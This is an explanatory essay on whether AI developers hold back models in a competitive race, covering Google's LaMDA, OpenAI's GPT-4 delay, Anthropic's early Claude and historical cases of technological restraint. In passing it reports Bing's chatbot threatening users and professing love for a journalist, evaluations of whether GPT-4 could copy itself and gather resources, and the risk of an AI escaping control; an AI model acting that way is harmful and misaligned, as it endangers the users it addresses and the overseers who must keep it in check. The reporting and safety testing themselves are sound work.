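
In May 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google presented LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, but kept it from the general public. Its researchers published a paper in January 2022 describing how they had trained LaMDA to give safer and better-sourced answers, and Google began a limited public trial that August.

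Safety was only one reason for the caution. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had much more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. Google also earned most of its money from advertising beside search results, which a chatbot might displace. Two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release it, and founded a chatbot company.

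By the autumn of 2022, Google was probably holding back a model while OpenAI had a better one. Google could not have known this from public information, and may have thought it had time to wait. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. GPT-4 later scored 86% on a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 75% for the best published result from a Google model.

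ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model than GPT-4, appeared on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up its reviews. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to users in March, less than four months after ChatGPT.

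Google held back and still regained first place on public tests in November 2025. But its restraint did little for safety in the long run, because the company loosened its reviews as soon as a rival succeeded. To repair some of the damage from holding back, Google reportedly spent about $2.7 billion in 2024 on a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought Shazeer back.

### Seven months with GPT-4

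OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, seven months after the model finished training. OpenAI said in the system card, a safety report published with the model, that it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvement before the launch, and in the announcement that it spent six months aligning the model. Some of this work presumably overlapped with training and with ordinary product development.

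More than 50 outside experts tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, and OpenAI used their findings to train it further. OpenAI reported that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for disallowed content. Outside evaluators also tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. The work was useful, but it mostly improved the behaviour of a model that was too weak to be very dangerous.

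The system card also gives a competitive reason for the delay. OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would make other developers race and cut their safety standards. Forecasters it consulted thought that waiting another six months would reduce this danger, but OpenAI released the model without waiting that long.

OpenAI had already intensified the race by launching ChatGPT during the delay. GPT-4 also reached the public early, because Microsoft had been using a version of it in its Bing chatbot since February. Despite OpenAI's careful testing, its partner had released the model in a much less reliable form, and the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist.

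OpenAI kept its lead despite the delay. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release, which means no competitor released a better model until roughly 19 months after it finished training. OpenAI waited for a little over a third of that time before launching GPT-4. A company with a two-month lead could not wait nearly as long without losing it.

OpenAI could not have been sure of this margin in advance. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay is an early example of a developer giving up a possible commercial advantage for safety, but Anthropic was then a small company with far less revenue at stake than it has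 now.

Both companies held back a finished model, which is easier than stopping work on the next one. In April 2023, responding to a public letter that asked developers to pause, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He did not present this as a pause, and OpenAI kept building on GPT-4.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

Restraint was easier when a leader had few rivals. Three governments could negotiate a test moratorium, and OpenAI had no close competitor when it held GPT-4 back. In late 2026, an American developer in the lead has at least one domestic competitor at about its level, and several Chinese developers are some months behind.

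Restraint was also easier when people could see what others were doing. Biologists published their experiments and governments could detect most nuclear tests, but the German bomb project and GPT-4 were secret. A developer can keep a finished model secret for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so a rival's silence is poor evidence that it has stopped development.

Whether a leader holds back probably depends most on the size of the prize. A biologist who waited seven months might lose credit for a discovery but could still have a successful career. Competition became fiercer when the prize was a commercial drug, insulin. An AI that could do the work of skilled researchers would be worth far more.

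England's experience suggests that it is hard for a leader to control a very valuable technology. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that England banned the export of industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. The government eventually repealed the bans as futile. The paper adds that history offers few, if any, examples of governments regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold, because such technologies are rare.

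One difference between AI and the atomic bomb favours restraint. The bomb mainly endangered the country it might fall on, while an AI that escaped human control would also endanger its developer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that restraint can serve the US's own interests, and cites the American decision to structure its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. But this argument can persuade only a leader that believes in the danger. The nuclear example is also limited because the US was restraining the use of weapons it already had.

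### What wider surveys have found

Six well-known cases can't establish how often leaders hold back. Someone could choose the atomic bomb to show that restraint fails, or recombinant DNA to show that it works. Most famous technologies are also ones that somebody built, so a list drawn from memory will leave out many that nobody built.

Some people go further and claim that restraint is impossible in the long run. The Cosmos Institute quotes and disputes the view that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

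The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases that count against this view. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought their development inevitable. He had about 160 candidate cases but warned that many needed much more study. One difficulty is deciding whether anybody really held back. For example, a reader questioned whether early electric cars lost out for cultural reasons or because batteries were poor.

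AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines or treatments. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, estimates the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

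That is a strong counterexample to the claim that people always pursue a sufficiently valuable technology, but it is less useful for predicting what an AI company would do. Many countries would benefit from a cooler climate, and a country that waited could still benefit if another acted first. An AI company that waits may lose its customers, its staff and its influence over what happens next.

The surveys also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because that would require a comparable list of cases in which people had the same reasons to hold back but went ahead. The 160 candidates would be a large share of all cases if that list had 200 entries, but a tiny share if it had 20,000. Abandoning a technology is also a different decision from pausing for a few months in a close race and then resuming. Of the six cases here, the test moratorium is the closest to such a pause, and the US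 entered it only because its main rival agreed to stop too.
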